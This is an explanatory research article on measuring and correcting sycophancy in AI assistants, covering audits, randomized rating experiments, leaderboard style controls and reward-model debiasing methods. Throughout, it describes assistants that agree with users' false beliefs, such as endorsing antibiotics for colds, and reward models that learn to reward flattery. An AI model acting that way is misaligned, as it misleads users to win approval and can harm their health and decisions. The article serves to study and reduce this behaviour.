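The standard error of a success rate, the typical size of its chance error, is √(s(1 − s)/200), which is at most 3.5 points, when s is one half. In the table, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so the audit is too small to show whether corrections work more often. It is large enough to show that the 35-point lead in approval is not matched by a similar lead in success. Auditing 800 chats of each type would halve the standard errors.

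The estimates would be just as precise for a log of a hundred million chats, because the standard error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log. The sample does have to be random. If the company audited only rated chats, it would learn how ratings relate to success in those chats, but not how often the assistant succeeds overall. A random sample of all chats would measure the success rate, but if 1 to 3 percent of users leave a rating, 200 chats would contain only about two to six ratings, too few to estimate the ratings' error rates. To estimate both, the company needs two samples, or it has to ask the audited users what they thought.

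A method called prediction-powered inference combines a small audit with the large log. The analyst first guesses the success of every chat, then uses the audit to correct the average guess:

estimated success = average guess over all chats + average of (success − guess) over audited chats

This is essentially the doubly robust estimator from recommender systems, with "audited" replacing "recorded". Because the company chose which chats to audit, it knows exactly how likely each chat was to be audited, so the estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are bad.

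Bad guesses don't make the estimate more precise. If the analyst uses approval as the guess for agreeing answers, the estimate is still the correct 75 percent (87.5 − 12.5), but the standard error rises from 3.1 points to 3.6 because approval and success differ so often. If the log is large and the guesses are the best possible, the variance (the square of the standard error) falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between guess and success. In the table, the best guesses from approval reduce the variance by only about 2 percent for agreeing answers and 10 percent for corrections, so millions of ratings would add little to 400 checks. With an automated fact-checker whose guesses had a correlation of 0.8 with success, 200 checks would give as precise an estimate as about 550 without it.

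An audit also supplies the separate error rates that the noisy-rating formula requires. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that knowing one signal's error rates, given everything else the user did, is enough to recover the hidden truth, as long as the signal carries some information about it. But the formula can be very unstable. For the agreeing answers in the table, 1 − FN − FP is only 0.1, so a one-point error in approval becomes a ten-point error in success. In the surrogate loss, a single thumbs down would count as nine failures and minus eight successes. The error rates can also change with the assistant, since a new version that argues more persuasively will get more approval for its mistakes. To find out how often the new version succeeds, a company should audit it instead of converting its approval with old error rates.

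Correcting the average score of each type also wouldn't be enough for training, because it would change the scores of true and false endorsements by the same amount. The reward model needs audited examples of both, and 400 labels are far fewer than reward models usually learn from.

### Auditors with the same bias

Auditors can make the same mistakes as users. Sharma and colleagues found that persuasive arguments for misconceptions misled some crowd-workers who had no stake in the answer. Language models are cheaper auditors, but Pan and colleagues say these models may favor verbose answers that are factually wrong. A model trained on preference data may also have learned to favor agreement.

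In the thousand chats, an auditor who passes 30 percent of the wrong agreeing answers and rejects 10 percent of the right corrections would report success rates of 30 and 90 percent. The agreeing answers would look better than they are, but the corrections would still rank higher. An auditor who passes 80 percent of the wrong agreeing answers and rejects 40 percent of the right corrections would report 80 and 60 percent, the same as the approval rates. The standard error would still be no more than 3.5 points, because it doesn't include mistakes that auditors make consistently.

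The order is correct in this example if the auditor's two error rates add up to less than 1. The noisy-rating method required the same of users' error rates. This condition is easier to defend for a pharmacist with a reference book than for a user who wants to hear that the leftover pills will help. A company can also test it by mixing in answers it already knows to be right or wrong, including some that agree with the user and some that correct the user, and counting the auditor's mistakes on each kind.

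Two auditors help only if they make different mistakes. If each independently passes 30 percent of the wrong answers, 9 percent will get past both. If they share a misconception, both may pass the same 30 percent, and their perfect agreement will make them look reliable.

For factual questions, the company can also hide the user's beliefs from the auditors. An auditor who sees only the question of whether antibiotics cure colds, and the claims made in the answer, can't side with the user. This doesn't work for advice about a quarrel with a friend, where the user's account is most of the evidence. For such advice, the auditors would also have to decide what counts as a successful answer before they could check one.

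## What can randomized experiments separate?

An audit shows whether answers worked, but a randomized experiment can show why people approved of them. The experimenter changes part of a conversation at random and compares the ratings. To measure how much approval comes from agreement, the experimenter has to vary agreement separately from correctness, which rarely happens in ordinary chat logs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat prompts and answers as treatments. They require that every combination of features such as topic and tone have some chance of appearing, and that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the rater's judgment. If both conditions hold, choices between texts in the data can predict choices between new texts with the same features.

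### Qualities that usually go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations of two qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following, are rare. They took answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, each scored on both qualities, and simulated a rater who gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They trained reward models on 15,000 of this rater's choices without including the scores. The correlation between the two qualities ranged from 0 to 0.9 across four versions of the training data.

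| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs like those in training | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the qualities conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

In the conflicting pairs, one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell towards the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would hardly notice a problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic.

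The models did worse because the two qualities conflicted in few of their training pairs. If the differences in the two qualities follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which they conflict is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. That share is half when ρ is 0, but only 14 percent when ρ is 0.9. More data would eventually make up for this, because every combination occurs in some pairs. Agreement and correctness conflict when the user is wrong, so if most users state true beliefs, a reward model's training data contains few conflicts.

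### When people rate answers to their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested what happens when a rater's aim influences the prompt. In part of HH-RLHF, crowd-workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the rest, they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the labels mark the less harmful answer as preferred. An augmented version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the choice a rater concerned with harmlessness would make between answers to an ordinary request. The researchers trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 choices, with each rater's aim as an input.

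When the rater's aim always matched the type of prompt in the training data, all three models scored below 55 percent on mismatched combinations. The simplest scored 54.9 percent, and the most elaborate, which was trained to discard anything in the text that revealed the rater's aim, scored 53.5 percent. When 10 percent of the training examples were mismatched, the elaborate model scored 58.9 percent and the simplest 55.9 percent. With 20 percent mismatched, they scored 61.3 and 56.7 percent. The elaborate model outperformed the simplest only when the training data included some mismatched examples. A company could create such examples by assigning prompts to raters at random instead of letting them write their own.

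A rater's beliefs could cause the same kind of confounding as a rater's aims. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds will ask about antibiotics for a cold, and will prefer the answer that gives a pill schedule because it seems correct. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement, and because of it they conjecture that reward models and assistants become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts.

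Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people favor agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. The closest evidence is a comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's real users but only 3.4 among HH-RLHF's workers, who played the user. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These results are compatible with the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, populations and instructions. A direct test would have the person who wrote each prompt and a randomly chosen stranger judge the same pair of answers.

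Independent raters would help less if the misconception were more common. Suppose people who hold it prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, and everyone else prefers it 20 percent of the time. Ratings from authors who hold the misconception would then reward agreement. If 30 percent of the population shares it, randomly chosen strangers prefer the agreeing answer only 32 percent of the time, so their ratings reward correction. If 90 percent share it, strangers prefer the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time, and changing the raters achieves little. Strangers also know less about what the author needed, which matters more for advice than for facts.

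### What to randomize

An experimenter can randomize several parts of a conversation, and each choice makes a different comparison fair.

| What is randomized | Fair comparison | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| The model version | Approval of two versions | Agreement, accuracy, tone and everything else that differs between them |
| The answer shown | Approval of two answers to the same prompt | Agreement and correctness, if the prompt states a factual belief |
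| The rater | Judgments of the same answers by authors and strangers | Everything the raters like about the answers |
| The user's stated view | Approval of the same answer when it agrees and when it disagrees | Agreement and any other effect of changing the prompt |

Randomizing which version of a model people use is easiest, and companies do it routinely, as in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did the same with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no such instructions. In one of the paper's two studies, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned version.

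The accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction and trust. But on a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the baseline and 9 percent for the most sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the study does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer.

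More sycophancy does not always increase approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, either alone, after chatting with a standard assistant, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one. The standard assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic assistant was 59 points more likely. People found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

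Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant difference in ratings between their baseline and the two sycophantic versions. Perhaps people dislike an assistant that is less agreeable than they are used to, but don't like a more agreeable one any better. If so, an estimate of how much agreement raises approval at one level of sycophancy may not apply at another.

### Known propensities from random assignment

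Paid annotators often judge whatever text a platform sends them. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that many existing datasets are therefore randomized experiments. Their method, causal preference optimization, trains a language model on such data, where each record is a single text with one reader's numerical response.

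The target of estimation is V(f), the average response if randomly chosen people read texts written by a new model, f. Write P_R(x) for the probability that the experiment assigned text x, and P_f(x) for the probability that the new model would write it. With n readers, where reader i gave response Y_i to text x_i,

estimate of V(f) = (1/n) Σ Y_i · P_f(x_i) / P_R(x_i)

This is inverse propensity scoring with an added factor, P_f. Dividing by P_R corrects for how likely the experiment was to assign each text, and multiplying by P_f weights the text by how likely the new model is to produce it. The experimenter set P_R, so nobody has to estimate it from behavior. The method needs overlap, meaning that every text the new model might produce had some chance of being assigned.

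Suppose an experiment shows people who believe antibiotics treat colds either the pill schedule or the correction, with equal probability. They approve of the schedule 80 percent of the time and the correction 60 percent. A new model would write the schedule 90 percent of the time and the correction 10 percent, so each rating of the schedule gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each rating of the correction gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 78 percent, which is the approval the new model would receive. Random assignment has removed the confounding, but training still rewards agreement because it favors the model with the highest expected approval, V, and that model always writes the schedule.

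Lin and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, which adds a model g that predicts the response to any text:

(1/n) Σ [P_f(x_i) / P_R(x_i)] · (Y_i − g(x_i)) + average of g over texts from f

The estimate is unbiased even if g is badly wrong, because the assignment probabilities are known, as in a random audit. Developers can therefore train g on large, confounded datasets and correct it with a smaller randomized one.

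The researchers tested this protection with an experiment in which people read passages about the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020, then rated how far the United States should support Hong Kong. They trained g on the same responses with every sign reversed. A method that relied on predictions alone, much as standard training relies on a reward model, produced significantly worse texts than with g trained on the original signs. The doubly robust method's texts did not get worse.

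GPT-4 judged which texts were better, and its agreement with human judges was low, although agreement among the humans was no higher. The researchers also replaced the known assignment probabilities with estimates from a language model because the estimates worked better in practice, but this gives up part of the theoretical guarantee.

The Hong Kong experiment is also a useful model for studying chat answers. The experimenters assembled each passage from randomly chosen themes, such as bravery or mistreatment, so they could vary one theme independently of the others. A chat company could likewise vary an answer's length, its bluntness, and whether it includes a compliment. Language models can write such variants cheaply, and developers already use synthetic rewrites to train reward models. But the company can't vary whether an answer agrees with a false belief without also changing whether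 the answer is correct.

### Why the user's belief has to vary

For the antibiotics question, randomizing the answer shows only that the schedule leads by 20 points. That lead is the effect of agreement minus the effect of correctness. It would be the same if agreement added 20 points and correctness added none, or if agreement added 80 and correctness added 60. A larger experiment on the same question would not separate the two effects.

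An experiment that also includes users with true beliefs can provide the missing information. Suppose we flip a coin to choose whether each user gets a right or a wrong answer, every user rates the answer they get, and the approval rates are as follows.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief is true | 90% (agrees) | 40% (disagrees) |
| User's belief is false | 60% (disagrees) | 80% (agrees) |

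Right answers average 75 percent approval and wrong answers 60 percent, so correctness adds 15 points on average. Agreeing answers average 85 percent and disagreeing ones 50 percent, so agreement adds 35 points.

The same result follows from two equations. When the belief is true, the right answer also agrees, so its 50-point lead is the sum of the two effects. When the belief is false, the wrong answer's 20-point lead is their difference:

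agreement + correctness = 50

agreement − correctness = 20

The solution is again 35 and 15. It would not change if users with false beliefs rated every response more generously, because that would raise both numbers in their row equally.

The calculation is valid only if each effect is the same size in both rows. That is questionable, because people with a false belief are probably worse at recognizing the right answer. Suppose agreement adds 20 points for everyone, while correctness adds 30 points for users who are right and nothing for users who are wrong. The leads would be 20 + 30 = 50 and 20 − 0 = 20, as in the table, but the calculation would attribute 35 points to agreement instead of the true 20.

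Randomizing the stated view can check this assumption. Raters would judge the same answers to the same question, but the user in the prompt would suggest the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer. When the user suggests no answer, raters can't favor the one that agrees with the user, so the right answer's lead measures the effect of correctness alone. If that lead is 15 points, agreement adds 35 points in each row. If it is 25 points, agreement adds 25 points when the stated belief is true and 45 when it is false.

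This design makes the experiment less realistic. Raters read a view that the experimenter wrote, so when an answer agrees with it, they aren't being told that they were right. Real users hold the beliefs they express, but an experimenter can't ethically give people a false belief about medicine. A sensible study might include both raters who are shown a view and users who already hold one, and compare the results.

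### Subtracting the agreement premium

If agreement earns 35 points, an analyst can subtract 35 from the approval of every agreeing answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief is true | 55 | 40 |
| User's belief is false | 60 | 45 |

The right answer now leads by 15 points in both rows. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because any deduction between 20 and 50 points puts the right answer first in both rows. In the thousand chats, where every belief was false, subtracting the whole effect of agreement could at best produce a tie. Here the users with true beliefs provide evidence that people also value correctness.

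Reward models usually work in log-odds, where the same calculation gives 1.79 for agreement and 0.81 for correctness. If an assistant initially agrees with false beliefs half the time, training at strength 1 on the original ratings raises that rate to 73 percent, while training on the corrected ratings lowers it to 31 percent.

The correction also weakens the reward for agreeing with users who are right. If the assistant initially gives these users the right answer half the time, training on the original ratings raises this to 93 percent, compared with only 69 percent for the corrected ones. When nine in ten users are right, agreement is a useful clue to correctness, so the original ratings produce more right answers overall, about 87 percent against 69. With stronger training, the corrected ratings do better. At strength 5, they produce about 98 percent right answers, compared with about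 90 percent for the original ratings, which lead the assistant to give wrong answers to almost all users with false beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting a penalty only when the user's belief is false. In the example, a penalty of 0.98 at strength 1 would hold agreement at its original 50 percent. But their method requires someone to identify the false beliefs. On a plain question of fact, a company that could do this reliably could also reward the right answer directly. With the experimental correction, the company has to identify false beliefs only during the experiment, and afterwards only has to detect agreement.

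The correction doesn't remove other kinds of flattery. An answer can praise the user's question, exaggerate the quality of their essay or sound more confident than the evidence allows, without endorsing a stated belief. An experimenter can randomize these features too, but only after identifying them. The correction also subtracts an average premium for agreement, which can be too small for users with a cherished belief. If agreement adds 60 points for these users and correctness adds 15, a wrong answer that agrees with them leads a correct one that doesn't by 45 points. Subtracting the average premium of 35 still leaves the wrong answer 10 points ahead.

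The measured outcome is still approval, so the corrected score favors correct answers only to the extent that people recognize and value them. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately improved evaluations by language models but made no significant difference to those by crowd-workers. If raters can't spot an error, removing the reward for agreement will not make them penalize it.

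### Controls for style on real votes

Chatbot Arena uses a regression to make a similar correction without an experiment. Visitors vote between answers from two models, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site added differences in style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ_k · z_k)

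Each z_k is the difference between the two answers on feature k, divided by their total on that feature and then rescaled. Each γ_k is the estimated effect of that feature. Because of the division, a 20-word difference in length counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 words but very small between answers of 500 and 520 words.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a length difference of one rescaled unit gives the longer answer a 56 percent chance of winning. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

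The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. The regression also leaves out correctness, so its coefficients could include some of the effect of correctness in the same way. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Part of the apparent effect of length may therefore be a reward for quality. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

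In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". In the regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. This analysis is also observational, so positive answers may differ from neutral ones in quality.

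Neither regression measures agreement. LMArena instructed the tone classifier to ignore the user's messages, so its labels don't distinguish cheerful answers that endorse the user's view from cheerful answers that contradict it. Adding agreement to the regressions would be easy, but the estimate would be misleading without correctness. In the two-by-two example, suppose 80 percent of users hold true beliefs and a coin still decides which answer they get. Agreeing answers average 88 percent approval and disagreeing ones 44 percent, so agreement appears to add 44 points instead of 35. Subtracting 44 points for agreement would leave the right answer only 6 points ahead among users with true beliefs.

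Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that periodically asks users to compare their current model's answer with one from a randomly selected opponent. Random selection prevents users from choosing the opponent, but it doesn't make length independent of quality, and the leaderboard also relies on regression controls for length, formatting and loading time. In 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference, so accuracy doesn't have to be inferred from votes.

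### The cost of showing people wrong answers

Half the conversations in the two-by-two experiment contain a wrong answer, which either confirms a user's mistake or tells a user who is right that they are wrong. A paid study with 200 ratings in each cell would need 800 ratings, 400 of them for wrong answers, and the standard error of the agreement effect would be about 3 points. In a live product where 2 percent of users leave a rating, collecting that many ratings would take about 40,000 conversations, half of them with deliberately wrong answers. The result could still be biased, because users choose whether to leave a rating even when answers are assigned at random.

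That would be indefensible for medical questions. Cheng and colleagues found that even a single sycophantic conversation left participants less willing to repair a conflict. Naveed and Fain obtained ethics board approval and informed consent, paid participants about $20 an hour and restricted the conversations to harmless topics. But their policy questions had no right answers, so the study could not have filled in the two-by-two table.

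Trivia questions would be safer if the experimenter told participants the right answers afterwards. Showing both answers side by side would also keep anyone from seeing only the wrong one, although people may be harder to fool when the correction is in front of them. In either case, the result might not carry over to questions about health or money. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that higher stakes went with a stronger preference for agreement in one dataset and a weaker one in another.

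Some useful experiments require no wrong answers. A company could give every user with a false belief a correct answer and randomize only whether the correction is blunt or gentle. This would test Naveed and Fain's suspicion that people object partly to how an assistant disagrees, though it would not measure the agreement premium. If a gentle correction earned 75 percent approval instead of 60, the wrong answer's lead in the example would shrink from 20 points to 5 without any adjustment to the ratings.

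## Can a reward model be trained to ignore agreement?

To subtract an agreement premium from ratings, a company first has to measure it with an experiment. Several research groups have instead tried training the reward model so that unwanted features can't affect its scores. They treat sycophancy as one of these features, along with length and formatting.

### What it means to ignore a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a definition from earlier work on text classification. (They are a different group from the developers of ImplicitRM.) Let T be a prompt together with an answer, and let Z be the unwanted feature. T(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z. A reward r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

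r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) for all values z and z'

If Z is whether an answer opens with a compliment, the answer must get the same reward with or without it.

To check directly whether a reward is invariant, a developer would need both versions of every text. Wang and colleagues consider that impractical in most cases, since nobody can say exactly what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. They instead enforce a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of Z across the dataset. In their causal model, every invariant reward meets this condition, but they acknowledge that not every reward that meets it is invariant. For example, a reward could favor agreement with half of the users and disagreement with the other half, and its scores would still have the same distribution for agreeing and disagreeing answers.

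### Matching distributions

The method divides answers into groups by their value of Z and penalizes differences between the groups. Its measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. To compute it, one searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between two groups, then squares that difference. The training loss is

average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λ · (sum of MMD over all pairs of groups)

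The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all answers that have the feature with all answers that lack it. The conditional version makes this comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers.

If Z is agreement, the unconditional version has a problem whenever most users are right. Suppose 80 of 100 users hold a true belief, and a coin flip determines whether each gets a right or wrong answer.

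| | Agreeing answers | Disagreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |

A perfect reward model would score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Agreeing answers would then average 0.8 and disagreeing ones 0.2, so the model would incur a penalty. If each of the four kinds of answer has a single score, the distributions for agreeing and disagreeing answers match exactly only when the 40 right agreeing answers score the same as the 40 wrong disagreeing ones, and the 10 wrong agreeing answers score the same as the 10 right disagreeing ones. The groups of 40 are the right and wrong answers given to users with true beliefs, and the groups of 10 are those given to users with false beliefs. A reward model that fully satisfies the condition therefore gives right and wrong answers the same score for every user. If half the users were right, all four groups would have 25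 answers and the perfect reward model would incur no penalty.

The conditional version avoids this problem if raters always choose the right answer. All preferred answers are then right and all rejected ones wrong, so the method requires only that right answers score the same whether or not they agree. This addresses Bhattacharjee and colleagues' concern that even honest ratings can teach a reward model to favor agreement in general. But if raters always choose the agreeing answer, the preferred answers include no disagreeing ones to compare with, so the conditional version has no effect.

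### Removing "Yes, you are right"

To test their method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' dataset. In every prompt, the user suggested the correct answer but said they weren't sure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer 80 percent of the time and of the rejected answer 20 percent of the time. They trained reward models on these pairs, used them to train a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt.

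With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared for 92.67 percent of test prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.64 percent and the conditional version to 19.78 percent. (The paper is inconsistent about whether a prompt counted when any of the 50 answers contained the phrase or only when all of them did.)

The effect is large, but the user was right in every prompt, so the phrase was always true and the models learned to stop confirming correct beliefs. The sycophancy results also don't show whether the answers remained accurate.

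Wang and colleagues did measure accuracy in another experiment. They trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. Both versions raised accuracy on Yelp reviews to at least 94 percent, from between 59 and 79 percent. On film reviews that didn't mention the concept, the unconditional version raised average accuracy from about 74 to 88 percent, but the conditional version, which had done best at removing the phrase, lowered it to about 61.

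### Separating hidden causes

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden variables generate each text and that all of them can in principle be recovered from it. Some depend on the unwanted feature, and the rest are independent of it. The paper's method, CARD, tries to isolate the independent variables and train the reward model on those alone.

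CARD first trains an encoder that compresses each text into two sets of numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the text from both. During this training, one set must be independent of a label for the unwanted feature, such as whether the answer contains a certain phrase. The reward model then takes only that set as input.

Ng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this approach recovers all the information in the independent variables and nothing else. The main condition is that the label must have a rich enough influence on the text, meaning that any event involving the dependent variables must have a different probability under at least two values of the label.

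The guarantee's usefulness depends on how the variables to keep are defined. When most users are right, correctness is not independent of agreement, so CARD would have to discard correctness along with agreement.

A second theorem needs no label and relies instead on differences between raters. If one rater likes jargon and another likes lists, but both value accuracy, comparing their ratings can reveal the quality they both value. The theorem assumes that all raters care about every legitimate quality and that no illegitimate quality appeals to all of them. Ng and colleagues point out that an unwanted factor shared by every rater could not be told apart from a legitimate one. A liking for agreement could well be such a factor. Their experiments test only the version with a label.

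Their sycophancy test improves on the earlier one by including users who suggest a wrong answer. In the training data, "Yes, you are right." appeared in the preferred answer for 80 percent of prompts where the user was right, and in the rejected answer for 20 percent of prompts where the user was wrong. The researchers varied these rates in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy at picking the correct answer. CARD scored 63 percent, the MMD method 54 percent, random guessing 49 percent and an ordinary reward model 47 percent.

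CARD scored within 5 points of a reward model trained on data without the phrase, so it removed most of the harm the phrase had done. But where CARD scored 63 percent, the model trained on clean data could not have scored much above 68. All the trained models were built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and were poor at recognizing correct answers even without a misleading phrase.

### Penalizing information about the feature

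Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that matching distributions is too strict and can force answers of different quality towards the same score. Their method, DIR, penalizes mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The mutual information between two variables is zero exactly when they are independent. DIR trains the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its predictions' mutual information with the unwanted feature low.

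Mutual information is hard to compute for long texts, so DIR estimates an upper limit. A small classifier predicts which of the two answers in a pair is more sycophantic from the reward model's internal representations of them. Training penalizes the reward model to the extent that these predictions fit the pair's true label better than labels taken from other pairs. The classifier and the reward model train in alternation, so the classifier is repeatedly updated to detect whatever traces of the feature remain.

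The objection to MMD still partly applies to DIR. If 80 percent of users are right, a perfect reward model prefers the agreeing answer in 80 percent of pairs. Its predictions then carry 0.19 nats of information about agreement, which DIR would penalize. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the weight of the penalty.

Li and colleagues tested DIR on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, after inserting "Yes, you are right." into some of the answers. In the hardest setting, they altered 80 percent of the data and put the phrase in the preferred answer 70 percent of the time. They tested the reward models on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer. An ordinary reward model picked the better answer 79.7 percent of the time, while DIR did so 86.2 percent of the time. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the model's internal representation without targeting a particular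 feature, reached 84.0 percent.

The other settings make it doubtful that all of this gain came from ignoring the phrase. Across three levels of contamination, DIR beat the ordinary model by an average of 4.8 points when the phrase was more common in preferred answers. When the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so there was no bias toward it to remove, DIR still led by an average of 5.1 points.

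### Using an adversary

The methods above, except for Ng and colleagues' untested variant, need a label for the feature they are meant to ignore. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to do without one. It uses an encoder to split the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A small extra network, the adversary, is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part. The encoder is trained to make those predictions worse, by reversing the sign of the adversary's learning signal before it reaches the encoder. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which keeps the encoder from discarding information.

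In the sycophancy test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30 percent of all answers in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on the main test sets was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data. The new method's accuracy fell 1.7 points, to 70.6 percent.

The design seems poorly suited to real sycophancy. The adversary drives anything that predicts raters' choices out of the non-causal part. If raters reward agreement, agreement predicts their choices, so it belongs in the causal part and still affects the reward. The same should be true of the planted phrase. The robustness in the test may instead come from another loss term, which limits how much information the causal part can hold.

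### What a planted phrase can test

Testing whether a reward model ignores a fixed phrase can expose a bad debiasing method, because a method that fails on a fixed phrase is unlikely to work on anything subtler. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the method would reduce sycophancy. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" doesn't express agreement with anything. "Yes, you are right." does, but a developer could delete it from a dataset with a text search.

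Answers often agree with a user without saying "yes" or "right". For example, giving someone with a cold a schedule for taking leftover antibiotics endorses their belief that the drugs will help. An answer can also flatter by praising a weak essay, or mislead by listing the infections that antibiotics cure without mentioning that they don't cure colds. The assistants that Cheng and colleagues studied usually accepted the user's framing of a personal problem, which an assistant can do without explicitly agreeing. A more informative test would train a reward model to ignore a phrase that signals agreement, then measure whether it still favored answers that endorse a false belief in other ways.

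The planted phrases also differ from real sycophancy because they could not have influenced people's choices. In all four tests, the researchers added the phrase to pairs that already had a preferred answer. Real agreement does influence raters, so a reward model that ignores it will predict their choices less accurately. This difference may not matter much for MMD, CARD and DIR, because they penalize a labeled feature regardless of why it correlates with approval. But the labels in these tests were perfect, while labels for agreement in ordinary answers would have to come from people or a classifier, and both make mistakes.

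### Training on rewritten answers

A language model can now write the counterfactual texts that Wang and colleagues considered infeasible to obtain. In counterfactual data augmentation, a developer asks the model to add flattery to an answer and change nothing else, then trains the reward model on the result.

When a language model rewrites an answer to add flattery, it rarely changes only the flattery. Suppose a plain answer scores 2.0 and a flattering rewrite scores 2.6, but the rewrite also fixed a clumsy sentence, which was worth 0.5. The flattery then added only 0.1. RATE, a protocol by Reber and colleagues, deals with this by having the language model rewrite twice, first to add the flattery and then to remove it. The second rewrite is plain but keeps the improved sentence, so it scores 2.5, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of 0.1. This works to the extent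 that both rewrites introduce the same side effects.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to measure how reward models respond to flattery, length, lists, jargon and vagueness. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair of plain and flattering answers, and the majority chose the flattering one about half the time. Four reward models chose it slightly less often, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

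The researchers then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the models on the new pairs along with some ordinary ones. This reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the models already chose flattering answers less often than people did.

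Overcorrection is likely because flattery was added only to answers that had already lost, so the new pairs taught the models to penalize flattery rather than ignore it. A developer could teach a model to ignore flattery by adding it equally often to winning and losing answers, or by training the model to give an answer the same score with and without flattery.

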